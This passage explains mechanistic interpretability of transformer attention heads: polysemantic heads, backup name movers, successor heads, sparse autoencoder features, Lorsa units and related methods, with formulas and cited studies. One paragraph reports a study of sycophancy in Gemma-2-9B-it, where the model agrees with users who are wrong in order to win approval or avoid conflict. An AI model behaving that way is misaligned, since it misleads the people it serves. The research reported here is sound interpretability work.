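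In individual examples of the head's simplest job, QK attribution paired a feature for "1" with a feature for the three digits after it, which suggests a rule covering every year from 1000 to 1999. Luger and colleagues then put each of these years into a fixed prompt and found that the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had shown.

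The obvious rule is right for 987 of the 1,000 years, so a test on 20 randomly chosen years would miss the exception 77% of the time. The exception would matter more in practice than its rarity suggests, because modern text often mentions the 1990s. The sweep found which years the rule fails for in one prompt, but not why it fails or whether it fails for the same years in other prompts.

### A head that selects more than answers

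Earlier work had described a head in the middle layers that answers multiple-choice questions. A query feature for "about to give an answer" matches a key feature for "correct answer", and the head copies the answer's label. On ordinary text, none of the head's strongest examples were multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues didn't find this surprising, because such questions are rare and a model is unlikely to have a whole head just for them.

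The attention patterns gave only a vague idea of what the head did instead. Principal components didn't help either, since the vectors formed one continuous cloud. A cloud could mean that the head has one job, or several jobs whose vectors overlap in the plot.

QK attribution was more useful. In a function that classifies sentiment and in a dialogue between two speakers, the head matched content that the model had marked as relevant with a signal that the model was about to produce content of that kind. The OV circuit copied the content every time. Finding multiple-choice answers seems to be one case of a more general job, finding content that is about to appear again.

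But the features involved differed in each example, so Luger and colleagues tested whether the head's weights map those features to similar keys. Two features can point in unrelated directions in the residual stream and still produce the same key. For instance, the key matrix $W_K = (1 \;\; 1)$ maps both $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ to 1. When Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights, the features with the closest keys were others that mark relevant content. By contrast, in the same test on the line-width head, only features about years had keys close to that of a year feature.

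Their best guess is that the answer-selection head does only one thing, but they aren't fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples and don't have a precise enough description to test on the rest. The lack of a precise description is a serious problem for anyone trying to match the head to an algorithm, because "copy whatever is relevant" predicts no attention pattern until someone defines "relevant", and almost any copying head could be made to fit it.

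The account of multiple-choice questions may also be incomplete. *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* argues that language models can't rely only on a feature that marks the correct option, because some questions can't be answered using one. It reports that models seem to use similar mechanisms for those questions and for others.

### A head that attends to the odd one out

The last case, another head in the middle layers, attended mostly between names of places, people and teams. It attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks", but not from "Nets", the team he is better known for. Luger and colleagues guessed that the head does not attend between names that belong together, and wrote sentences to test this. The head attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than to Modrić, who played for Real Madrid.

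They then built 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in one country, although one is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. A head with no preference would do this about 20% of the time.

The head's weights show how this works. Luger and colleagues compared country queries with city keys after subtracting each group's average. A country's query had a cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and about 0 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had a similarity of +0.17, so the head's query and key weights reverse the sign.

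This is strong evidence for the rule on sentences of this form, but a constructed sentence tests only the rule its writer had in mind. On ordinary text, the rule explained much less of the head's behavior. Some examples had nothing to do with places, and in others the head attended between places in the same region.

In one text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. QK attribution found a Zambia feature at "a", which reading the tokens alone would not have revealed. An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written the feature there.

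Replacing Ivory Coast with Zambia reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08, as the rule predicts. With the 51 other African countries, the median attention was 0.27, well above 0.08 but far below 0.87, so belonging to a different country explains only part of the head's response to Ivory Coast. Luger and colleagues conclude that they have isolated one part of what the head does with places.

### How many heads have several jobs

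Luger and colleagues picked heads that made good examples, so their cases can't show how common each outcome is. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues had earlier tried to estimate this by inspecting all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, and put the share of polysemantic heads at 90% or more (*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024).

For each layer, they trained a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the layer's output as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. They trained it on the outputs of all the heads placed end to end, so each feature direction $d_i$ divides into one slice $d_{i,k}$ per head. The length of a slice shows how much of the feature comes from head $k$:

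$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

They took the ten features with the highest share for each head, read texts on which those features were active, and judged whether the ten were related. All ten were closely related for 14 heads, while the other 130 heads (90.3%) had features that seemed unrelated.

Kissane and colleagues judged that these heads have several roles, and they could describe many of those roles. They rated about 80% of the features they sampled as interpretable. A head with two clear roles would count towards the 90%, so that figure can't show that most heads can't be interpreted. He and colleagues cite the result as a failure to interpret most of GPT-2's heads, which is different from the original claim.

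Kissane and colleagues call the method a rough heuristic. Ten features may not cover everything a head does, so a head that passes could still have another job, which is why they say "at least". But the estimate could also be too high, because they may have missed what a set of features has in common. For example, the answer-selection head's features for multiple-choice questions, sentiment and dialogue would look unrelated in a list, yet Luger and colleagues think the head probably has one job.

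Kissane and colleagues checked the judgement for one head without the autoencoder. The head's features suggested that it both copied digits from earlier in the text and completed web addresses, so they wrote separate prompts for the two tasks and ablated each head in the layer in turn. Removing this head hurt performance the most on both tasks. Kadem and Zheng point out that ablation shows that a head matters but not which function it serves. Separate prompts partly solve this problem, but only for tasks the researcher already suspects.

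The same study shows that heads with the same label can follow different rules. Two heads in GPT-2 small's sixth layer both count as induction heads. One attends to the predicted token even when only the current token matches, with an induction score of about 0.7. The other scores below 0.3 when only the current token matches, but above 0.7 when at least two tokens in a row match. The researchers also took real examples with a longer match and changed one token so that only a single token still matched. The second head's score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the first head still scored 0.43. A test on a random block repeated once would miss this difference, because nearly every position in the second copy has a long match.

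### Which jobs affect the predictions

A readable attention pattern may have little effect on what the model predicts. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) tested four heads in GPT-2 that attend between subjects and verbs. Redirecting all four to a wrong noun weakened the model's preference for continuations that fit the true subject, but the model still preferred them. The evidence that these heads mattered more than a random baseline was limited and conflicting.

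In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) measured what a head does by its effect on predictions. To find successor heads, which give the next item in a series, they passed tokens through the model's first MLP and then through a head's OV circuit. They counted a success when the next item scored higher than any other item in the series, and a head qualified if it succeeded on more than half of the tokens. They found successor heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

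This test shows what a head would write if it attended to a given token, but not when it attends there. Gould and colleagues therefore tested the strongest successor head in Pythia-1.4B on 128 random passages of 512 tokens. At every position, they replaced the head's direct contribution to the output with its average and measured the change in prediction error.

They identified four ways the head helped: giving the next item in a series, predicting items beyond the next one, completing acronyms, and copying earlier tokens. Giving the next item accounted for only 38.2% of the head's total reduction in error, and 28.7% fitted none of the four categories. Testing the head only on days and numbers would therefore have missed most of its contribution.

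These figures make the count of four look more certain than it is. Gould and colleagues found that the OV circuit generally favours later items in a series over earlier ones, so predicting a later item may be a side effect of the weights that predict the next item. Acronyms are a clearer case of a separate job. The categories also depend on loose rules. For example, an instance counted as copying if the correct token had occurred before and was among the five tokens that received the most attention.

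### Why several jobs need not mean superposition

He et al. cite successor heads as evidence for attention superposition. But Luger et al. compare a head with a neuron in an MLP layer to explain how a head can perform several functions without superposition.

A neuron writes along a single direction $u$. If it is equally active on French text and on dates, it adds the same vector, say $3u$, in both cases. Later layers can distinguish the two cases only by using the outputs of other neurons. A neuron with several meanings is therefore always part of a superposition.

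A head's output has many dimensions, up to 64 in GPT-2 small. Its OV circuit can handle several jobs as a sum

$$W_{OV} = \sum_m u_m v_m^\top$$

in which job $m$ reads along $v_m$ and writes along $u_m$. The line-width head could write $3u_1$ for a year and $3u_2$ for a line break. If the two directions are at right angles, a later layer that reads along $u_1$ gets 3 for the year and 0 for the line break, without help from any other head.

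Because the QK and OV circuits are separate, this works only if the head attends to a different kind of token for each job. The line-width head meets this condition, since it attends to a "1", the first part of a word and a line break.

A polysemantic head may also be in superposition, if its jobs overlap in their output directions or if other heads share those jobs. Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether the line-width head is in superposition. Ablating the whole head wouldn't settle the question, because it would disrupt all three jobs either way.

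## Checking whether several heads share one step

When no single head passes every test for a step of the program, the model may still perform the step with several heads. Four arrangements can produce this result:

| Arrangement | What each head does | Test that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | Performs the whole step, alongside others that do the same | Removing one copy has little effect, but removing them all has a large one |
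| Backups | Contributes little until the usual heads are missing | The head's contribution grows after the usual heads are removed |
| Readable shares | Performs a part of the step that a person can describe | The head matches a smaller program of its own on new texts |
| Heads that make sense only together | Nothing a person can describe | Only the weighted sum of the heads (their effective attention) matches the program |

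A model can combine these arrangements, and copies and backups often occur together.

### Copies and backups

In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild* traces how GPT-2 small continues a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model scores the correct name above the repeated one in 99.3% of such sentences. A short program gets the right answer by listing the names so far, dropping any name that occurs twice, and writing the one that remains. The paper identifies 26 heads that are mainly responsible for the model's answer and sorts them into seven classes.

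| Class | What the heads do |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the position after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction heads | Attend from the second "John" to the token after the first |
| S-inhibition heads | Attend from the last position to the second "John", and turn the name movers' attention away from that name |
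| Name movers | Attend from the last position to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | Attend like name movers, but lower the score of the name they find |
| Backup name movers | Take over from the name movers when those are missing |

The three name movers perform the same step. On average, they put 0.59 of their attention on the right name. When a name was passed through a name mover's OV circuit as if the head attended to nothing else, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. These results support both the pattern claim and the content claim for the last step of the program.

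The three name movers fail the removal test, even as a group. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all three with averages, the gap between the scores of "Mary" and "John" shrank by only 5%. Other heads had started copying the name, and the researchers labelled the eight strongest of these as backups. In the intact model, four of the eight already behave much like name movers. Two others attend equally to both names, one attends more to the first "John", and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses. The researchers suggested that backups result from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but they didn't test this.

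Backups make the removal of one head a poor measure of its role. Suppose head $h$ contributes $c_h$ to the score gap, and the contributions of the other components change from $c_k$ to $c'_k$ when it is gone. The measured drop is then

$$D_h = c_h - \sum_{k \ne h} (c'_k - c_k)$$

If the head contributes 1.5 and the others gain 1.3 in response, removing it lowers the gap by only 0.2. To measure $c_h$ itself, the researchers used path patching. They replaced a head's output with its output on a sentence with different names, but only along paths that reach the prediction without passing through another head, which kept the later heads' outputs fixed. By this measure, a copy's contribution is large from the start, while a backup's becomes large only after the main heads are removed.

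Two heads can also supply the same information with different attention patterns. The duplicate-token heads and the induction heads both give the S-inhibition heads the position of the first "John". The researchers replaced the outputs of both groups with outputs from sentences that changed this position signal. This caused at least 88% of the drop in the score gap that resulted from doing the same to the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but keeping its position caused less than 8% of that drop. A program that attends to the first "John" would match only the duplicate-token heads, although the induction heads also carry the position.

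Even the list of 26 heads is incomplete. When the researchers replaced all other heads with averages, the score gap was 3.10, compared with 3.56 in the full model. A smaller set without the backups and negative name movers came within 0.1 of the full model, so a set can match closely on this measure and still leave out heads that are involved. A stricter test is to remove the same heads from the proposed set and from the full model, and check that both lose about the same amount. The 26 heads passed this test when the researchers removed one class at a time or a random selection, but the smaller set did not. When the researchers searched for the worst case, however, they found removals that left the 26 heads and the full model up to 3.09 apart.

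### Readable shares that add up

Sometimes a step in the program is too large, and each head performs a smaller one. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, gave the language model Pythia-2.8B prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". An obvious program would look up the Colosseum's country in one step. Most of the mechanisms they found couldn't produce the right answer alone, but their contributions added up to it.

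Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and raise the scores of facts about it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Relation heads attend to "country of" and raise the scores of many countries, whatever the subject. Suppose a subject head adds 2 to "Italy" and "Rome", and a relation head adds 2 to "Italy", "Spain" and "France". "Italy" then totals 4, while "Rome", "Spain" and "France" total 2 each, although neither head alone scores "Italy" above the other words it raises.

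The heads' mistakes support this account. A subject head still raises the score of "basketball" when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". We would expect this from a head that lists facts about the subject, but not from one that looks up the requested fact.

Chughtai and colleagues separated these roles by dividing each head's output according to the positions it came from. If $u_t$ is the direction the model uses to score token $t$, a head's effect on that score at the last position $i$ is

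$$\sum_j A_{ij}\; u_t^\top W_{OV}\, x_j$$

apart from normalisation. Each term belongs to one earlier position $j$, so the terms for the subject's tokens and for the relation's tokens can be added separately. The researchers called a head a subject head if its subject total was on average more than ten times its relation total, and a relation head if the reverse was true. They called the rest mixed heads. A mixed head performs two readable shares at once, one from each part of the prompt.

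This division is imperfect because earlier layers may already have copied information about the Colosseum to the position of "country", so a term from that position can partly reflect the subject. Chughtai and colleagues saw signs of this in the mixed heads and warn that the method could give misleading results on longer texts.

A poorly chosen measure can hide a head's contribution, even one that is easy to interpret. The study of "Mary" and "John" measured the difference between the two names' scores, so it couldn't detect a head that raises every name's score by the same amount. Chughtai and colleagues point out that the 26 heads explain why the model predicts one name over the other, but not why it predicts a name at all.

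Heads can also build up a quantity from readable shares, as in the line-breaking task that Gurnee and colleagues studied. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds up token lengths to get a character count, which it represents as a position along a curve in a few dimensions. Attention heads "twist" such curves to estimate the distance to the end of the line, and the model arranges the estimates at right angles so that a linear boundary can separate the cases where it should break the line from the rest.

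Several heads could jointly estimate how many characters remain on a line. Suppose one head's output changes most when about 5 characters remain, and another's when about 15 remain. Each head covers only part of the line, but together they cover more of it than either does alone. A researcher could test for this by plotting each head's output against the true number of characters left. If each head computes an interpretable part of the estimate, its plot should have a simple shape that also holds on new texts, and the combined output should track the number of characters left more closely than any single head's output does.

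### Heads that make sense only together

The fourth arrangement is the hardest to establish, and researchers still dispute whether anyone has confirmed it in a language model. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* gives some evidence from a small attention-only model. Each prompt contains two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third picture for the model to label. By the end of training, the eight heads in the second layer attend to the correct label and copy it. They have to handle 12,800 character classes with only eight dimensions per head.

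As described earlier, these heads put about 0.8 of their attention on the correct label on average, and their patterns differ on individual sequences. To find out whether 0.8 was simply a failure to learn a sharper pattern, the researchers divided a head's attention scores by a temperature $T$ before the softmax:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}/T}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}/T}}$$

A temperature below 1 sharpens the pattern. If a head puts 0.8 on one label and 0.2 on the other, setting $T$ to 0.5 changes the weights to about 0.94 and 0.06.

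Sharpening a head improved its performance when the researchers switched off the other heads in the layer, but often made the model worse when they left all the heads on. They suggest that the heads are tightly coupled and that the layer stores its many label rules in superposition, though they call this "somewhat speculative, backed by preliminary evidence".

Imperfect copies could produce the same result. Suppose two heads copy labels with equal gain. On one sequence, the first head puts attention weights of (0.9, 0.1) on the correct and incorrect labels, and the second puts (0.4, 0.6). Their sum is (1.3, 0.7), so the layer favours the correct label. If the second head sharpens to (0, 1), the sum becomes (0.9, 1.1) and the layer favours the incorrect label, even though the second head alone would favour the incorrect label in both cases. In this example, the heads' outputs combine like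 a vote weighted by attention strength.

A researcher can separate the two explanations by examining the heads' errors across many sequences. Imperfect copies should make largely unrelated errors, which average out. If the heads can be interpreted only together, they should systematically correct each other's errors, so their weighted sum should match the program more closely than averaging alone would explain.

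Sharpening can also fail to reveal cooperation. In the earlier example, two heads with gains of 2 and −1 had patterns (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6), which combined to give (1, 0). If the first head is sharpened to (1, 0), the combination becomes (1.6, −0.6). The layer then puts even more weight on the right token, so accuracy may not fall, although the effective attention no longer matches the program. The test therefore has to compare the combined pattern with the program's prediction as well as measure accuracy.

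### Different heads, same step

Different heads may perform the same step at different points in training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) examined how Pythia models performed the name task and the task of giving the next item in a series at different stages of their training. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the finding as individual components changing while the algorithm stayed stable. If a head stops performing a step, researchers should therefore check whether another head has started performing it.

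The same heads can also take part in different algorithms when their inputs change, as the second layer's induction heads do in the model with handwritten characters. Early in training, first-layer heads attend to the previous token, and the model uses the pairings of characters and labels in the prompt. Later, these first-layer heads attend to their own position, and the model uses pairings it memorised in training, although the right label must still appear in the prompt. Once the second layer had formed, replacing its weights with those from the end of training hardly changed the model's behaviour at any stage.

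Bayat Makou and colleagues studied whether the components also change with the input. They gave five Pythia models a sequence of five words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five words again, so the correct next word was the target. They varied how common the words were in the training data, and used an automated search to find which connections between heads and MLPs the task needed. The search tests connections one at a time and removes each one if doing so barely changes the output. With five kinds of input, five models and three repetitions, it produced 75 circuits.

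In the largest model, two circuits for equally common words shared only 38.5% of their combined connections on average, compared with 36.6% for circuits for different frequencies. Most of the variation therefore came from the search, even though the circuits looked as if they specialised in common or rare words. Only 1–2% of the connections that seemed specific to one kind of input appeared in all three repetitions. When the researchers added such connections to those common to all five kinds, the accuracy gain on other inputs was 81–97% of the gain on the inputs the connections came from.

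The core of the circuits was much more stable. In the four larger models, the connections found for all five kinds of input did not give full accuracy on their own, but adding those found for three or four kinds recovered at least 99% of the shortfall. Previous-token and induction heads were concentrated among the components common to all five kinds. In the largest model, all 25 heads with the typical induction pattern were among these components.

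This is good evidence that one copying mechanism handles common and rare words, but it doesn't show that models always use the same mechanism for one task. As a control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to give a memorised answer after another. Their method correctly detected that the models used different components for the two cues. They also cite work in which changing the order of names in the "Mary" and "John" task led to systematically different circuits. Before concluding that a model has switched heads, a researcher should test whether the circuit found on one kind of input also works on the others.

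### Whether the group is specific to the step

Removing a group of heads may destroy a step only because the model needs those heads for almost everything. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* with six tasks, including addition, the name task and science questions. In each of five models, they used two automated methods to find the heads and MLP blocks that mattered on each example. They defined a task's circuit as the heads and blocks that mattered on at least half of its examples.

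These circuits were consistent from example to example. In a typical example, 88.6% of the circuit's components belonged to the task's circuit with one method and 78.4% with the other. But on average, removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were much more task-specific, with a difference of 29.4 or 26.8 points, but they were less consistent, as fewer than 5% of the neurons in a typical example's circuit belonged to the task's common set.

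This result is stronger evidence about whole circuits than about attention heads, because many of the components the tasks shared were MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six circuits from one method shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of those heads was an attention sink. Li and Subramani also found that their two methods often identified different components as important. Testing a group of heads therefore requires at least two controls, one that removes a random group of the same size and one that measures how much removing the original group harms an unrelated task.

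A compact representation also does not always mean that the model uses a specific group of heads. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They prompted Gemma-2-9B-it to agree out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. The approval-seeking version had the most compact representation. Adding its average shift along eight directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the change in behaviour.

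The researchers then removed each of 96 heads in six layers. They found 26 heads that mattered more for agreement out of warmth than for the other two versions, but none that mattered selectively for approval-seeking. They explain this by proposing that the model computes the approval-seeking version with heads that all three versions use. Heads in the layers they didn't test could be more selective. The study covers only one model, and the three kinds of sycophancy are the researchers' own categories.

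Jain and colleagues also removed heads in pairs. If $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the drops from removing each head alone and $D_{12}$ is the drop from removing both, the interaction is

$$I_{12} = D_{12} - D_1 - D_2$$

For one pair in the same layer, removing both heads did much more damage than removing either one alone, which the researchers interpreted as complementary computation. Two heads that do the same job would give the same result, because either can make up for the loss of the other. For other pairs, removing the second head did little extra damage, which they interpreted as redundancy. But this would also happen if one head used the other's output, because removing either would break the computation and removing the second would then change little.

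An interaction of zero is ambiguous too. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so if later layers respond linearly, the drop from removing two heads together equals the sum of the drops from removing each alone. This is true whether each head does a readable share of the step or the heads make sense only together. Pair removals can therefore narrow down the possibilities, but they can't identify the arrangement without the other tests.

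### A procedure for several heads

A researcher who suspects that several heads share a step can proceed as follows:

1. Measure each head's direct contribution in the intact model, then remove the heads one at a time. If a head contributes a lot but removing it does little damage, look for other heads whose contributions have grown.
2. Remove the heads in pairs and calculate the interactions. A large positive interaction suggests copies or backups, which the direct contributions from the first step can tell apart.
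3. Remove the whole group, and if the step survives, search again for backups. Compare the damage with that from removing a random group of the same size, and check the effect on an unrelated task.
4. Sharpen one head at a time, first with the rest of the group removed and then with it active. If sharpening helps only when the head is alone, check whether the heads' errors are unrelated or systematically cancel.
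5. Estimate each head's gain on one set of texts. Keep the gains fixed, add up the weighted patterns on new texts, and compare the total with the program's prediction. Score each head against a smaller program of its own on the same texts.

If the individual heads match smaller programs, the original step was too large and the researcher should divide it. If only the sum matches, the group is a better unit of analysis than the single head. If neither matches on new texts, these heads provide no evidence that the model performs this step of the program.

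## Replacing heads with units that can cross them

If only a weighted sum of heads matches a step of the program, the researcher needs a unit other than the head. Four methods search for such units automatically. They differ in how much of the original attention layer they keep, which limits the conclusions their units can support.

| Unit | What the method keeps | What it replaces or adds | Can a unit cross heads? |
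|---|---|---|---|
| Singular direction | Each head's weights, in new coordinates | A mask that weakens some directions | No |
| Autoencoder feature | All the attention patterns | The layer's output, rewritten as a few features | Yes, in what it writes |
| Lorsa unit | The layer's input, and its output as a target | All the weights and attention patterns | Yes |
| Rank-one part of the weights | The weights (as a sum of parts), the heads and the softmax | A prediction of which parts each token needs | Yes |

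### Singular directions inside a head

The most cautious method only changes coordinates. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

$$W = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

Each piece reads its input along one direction $v_k$ and writes along another, $u_k$, with strength $\sigma_k$. The reading directions are all at right angles to each other, and so are the writing directions.

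*Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) decomposes the QK and OV circuits of every head in this way, along with the MLP weights. A head with 64 dimensions then has about 64 directions that affect where it attends and about 64 that affect what it moves.

To find out which directions a task needs, they give each one a mask $m_k$ between 0 and 1. A direction in the OV circuit receives a share $m_k$ of its normal input and a share $1 - m_k$ of its input on a slightly altered prompt with a different right answer. With a mask of 0, the direction still carries a realistic signal, but one that doesn't help with the task. In the QK circuit the mask only weakens a direction, because mixing two prompts there would put two incompatible sets of scores through one softmax. Training changes only the masks, and minimises

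$$\text{KL}\bigl(p \,\|\, p_m\bigr) + \lambda \sum_k m_k$$

where the KL divergence measures how far the masked model's predictions $p_m$ are from the original predictions $p$, and the sum penalises every direction that the mask keeps.

On three tasks, including the one with "Mary" and "John", masks that kept few directions still closely reproduced the model's predictions. The name movers acted through only a few of their directions. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that a single head can hold several overlapping subfunctions, although they found some directions hard to interpret.

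The right angles can be a problem. Suppose a head does two jobs. One reads along (1, 0) and writes along (1, 0), and the other reads along (0.6, 0.8) and writes along (0, 1). Together they give the OV circuit

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

whose singular directions write along (1, 1) and (1, −1), apart from scaling. Each of these mixes the outputs of both jobs equally. The decomposition fails to separate the jobs because their reading directions aren't at right angles, and nothing in training forces them to be.

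The method also decomposes each head separately, so it may split a polysemantic head into its different functions, but it can't join the parts of a step that is spread across several heads.

### Features of the layer's output

A sparse autoencoder can join those pieces, at least on the output side. Kissane and colleagues placed the heads' outputs end to end specifically so that one feature could draw on several heads. If $z$ is this long vector at one position, the autoencoder approximates it as

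$$z \approx b + \sum_m f_m\, d_m$$

where the directions $d_m$ and the constant $b$ are the same for every text. The strengths $f_m$ are never negative, and nearly all of them are zero at any one position.

In GPT-2 small, between 3 and 21 features were active on an average token, depending on the layer. Replacing a layer's output with the approximation recovered 76% to 99% of the model's performance, where 0% is the performance with that layer's output set to zero. A layer of the larger model Gemma-2B was harder to approximate, with 90 active features and 75% recovered. The scale is fairly generous, since a layer that contributes little can score well even if the approximation misses some of what it does.

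There are two ways to trace a feature back to the heads. The length of each head's slice of $d_m$, which the estimate of polysemantic heads relied on, gives one fixed number per head. Direct feature attribution works on a particular text instead. The autoencoder calculates a feature's strength by taking the dot product of $z$ with a reading vector $w$, adding a constant, and setting negative results to zero. Because $z$ is a row of head outputs, the dot product at position $i$ splits up exactly:

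$$w \cdot z_i = \sum_h \sum_j A^h_{ij}\,\bigl(w_h \cdot W_V^h x_j\bigr)$$

Here $w_h$ is the slice of $w$ that belongs to head $h$. The sum has the same form as a layer's effective attention, with each head's pattern weighted by that head's contribution to the feature. If one head contributes 3 and another −1, the opposite signs show that the heads work against each other. This would not be visible from the slice lengths, which are never negative.

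Features can also reveal a variable that the heads' attention patterns don't show. Earlier work on the task with "Mary" and "John" had found that some heads pass on the position of the first "John", but hadn't established how they represent it. Kissane and colleagues removed the features of one layer's output one at a time and found three that mattered. All three respond to a repeated name and depend on whether its first occurrence came before or after "and".

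They tested this without the autoencoder by replacing the outputs of two attention layers at the second "John" with outputs from other prompts. These prompts had different names and extra text before and between the names, but the same order around "and". The model kept 93% of the gap between the two names' scores (relative to setting the two layers' outputs to zero). Changing only "and" to "alongside" left 43%. So a program that stores the name's absolute position, or its distance from the repeat, would have the wrong variable.

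However, the autoencoder takes the attention patterns as given, so it explains what the layer writes but not why any head attended where it did. Kissane and colleagues list the QK circuits among the things they leave unexplained. A RASP program predicts both the attention patterns and the output, so features of the output can test its *aggregate* steps much better than its *select* steps.

### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

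He and colleagues replace the attention patterns as well. Their method, Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), trains a new attention layer with thousands of very small heads to reproduce the output of the original layer. They call these Lorsa heads, but "units" avoids confusion with the original ones. Each unit works as follows:

1. It forms queries and keys from the residual stream and computes an attention pattern $A$ with a softmax, as an ordinary head does.
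2. It reads a single number from each position, $v_j = w_v \cdot x_j$.
3. It averages these numbers by its attention weights to get its activation, $z_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$.
4. If $z_i$ is among the $K$ largest activations in the layer at position $i$, the unit adds $z_i\, w_o$ to the output. Otherwise it adds nothing.

Training minimises the squared difference between the summed output and the original layer's output. Each unit's OV circuit is one-dimensional because it reads only along $w_v$ and writes only along $w_o$. This follows from the idea that the model represents each feature as one direction. The terms $A_{ij} v_j$ are the contributions of each earlier position to the unit's activation.

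| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Units active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate QK circuits per layer | 96 | 256 |
| Dimensions of each QK circuit | 64 | 128 |
| Attention parameters per layer, original | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Attention parameters per layer, Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

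The units share QK circuits in groups of 64 (128 in Llama), which saves parameters. He and colleagues would have preferred one-dimensional queries and keys too, but performance dropped sharply when the QK circuits had fewer dimensions than those of the original heads, so they kept the full size. A group that shares a circuit is almost an ordinary head, except that each of its output dimensions can switch off separately.

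To test whether Lorsa had simply copied the original heads' patterns, He et al. froze its QK circuits at the original weights. The layer then left 12.4% of the output variance unexplained, compared with 11.3% when the circuits were trained from random weights and 11.2% when they were trained from the original weights. The trained circuits therefore differ from the original ones in a way that helps slightly.

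#### The "you" unit and the sum 36+62

One unit in Pythia-160M performs induction only for the word "you". Its keys respond to positions where the current token is "you" and the previous token is some word X, such as "thank" or "with". When X appears again, its queries respond to X and the unit raises the score of "you". Two heads in the original layer contribute almost equally to this unit's output, so neither alone accounts for it. Both are induction heads by He and colleagues' test.

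In Llama-3.1-8B, the prompt "36+62=" shows how units can divide a step by content. Three units bring information about each number to the final position:

| Number | What the units respond to | What satisfies all three |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | A number from 27 to 43; a last digit of 4, 5 or 6; a last digit of 6, 7 or 8 | Only 36 |
| 62 | A number from 55 to 99; a number from 38 to 63; a last digit of 2 | Only 62 |

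The program "copy the first number" would predict the right place to attend in this step, but the units carry overlapping clues rather than the number itself. The clues can also change with the operation, so a description that covers only addition would be too narrow. For example, the unit for a last digit of 2 responds to the second number in addition problems, to the smaller number in subtraction problems, and only to 2 or 12 in multiplication problems.

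#### How many units span several heads

To find out which original heads a unit comes from, He and colleagues wrote each original head's output $a_h$ as a combination of the units' outputs $b_m$:

$$a_h \approx \sum_m c_{hm}\, b_m$$

This is an oblique projection, because the $b_m$ need not be at right angles. The original heads and the units have nearly the same total output, so the coefficients $c_{hm}$ for any one unit add up to about 1 across the heads and can serve as shares. He and colleagues averaged these shares over more than a million tokens and found the smallest number of heads whose shares together exceed 90%.

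The paper gives two different figures for how many units spread across several heads. The main text says about 25%. In the appendix, about half of the units in Pythia-160M come mainly from one head, a quarter from two, an eighth from three, and an eighth from more than three, which means about half spread across several heads. The 25% would fit the share that comes from at least three.

The count also depends on the 90% threshold. A unit with shares of 0.91 and 0.09 counts as belonging to one head, while a unit with shares of 0.88 and 0.12 counts as spanning two. If the count uses signed shares, it would also miss heads that cancel. A unit with shares of 1.5 and −0.5 would count as belonging to one head, because that head's share exceeds 90%, although the unit depends on both.

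#### How readable the units are

He and colleagues compared the Lorsa units with autoencoder features of the same layers in Pythia-160M. GPT-4o, a language model, read the eight texts on which a unit or feature was most active and wrote a description. It then used the description to predict activity on other texts, and more accurate predictions earned a higher score. They scored 100 units and 100 features per layer, once on predicting when each was active and once on predicting which earlier tokens contributed. Across the 24 comparisons, the Lorsa units did better in 6, worse in 3, and about the same in 15.

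The units are therefore about as readable as autoencoder features. Their 6 wins in 9 comparisons do not show that the units are better, because two equally readable methods would give a result at least that good about a quarter of the time. Both methods scored lower in deeper layers.

Some Lorsa units also behaved like known kinds of head, including name movers, successor heads and attention sinks. But most units were inactive, and early attempts failed to find units that supply queries or keys to units in later layers. The induction program depends on this kind of link because its previous-token step has to supply the keys for its matching step.

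### Splitting the weights themselves

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, from the interpretability company Goodfire and collaborators, keeps the original layer and divides up its weights. The method, adversarial parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts and a small remainder:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

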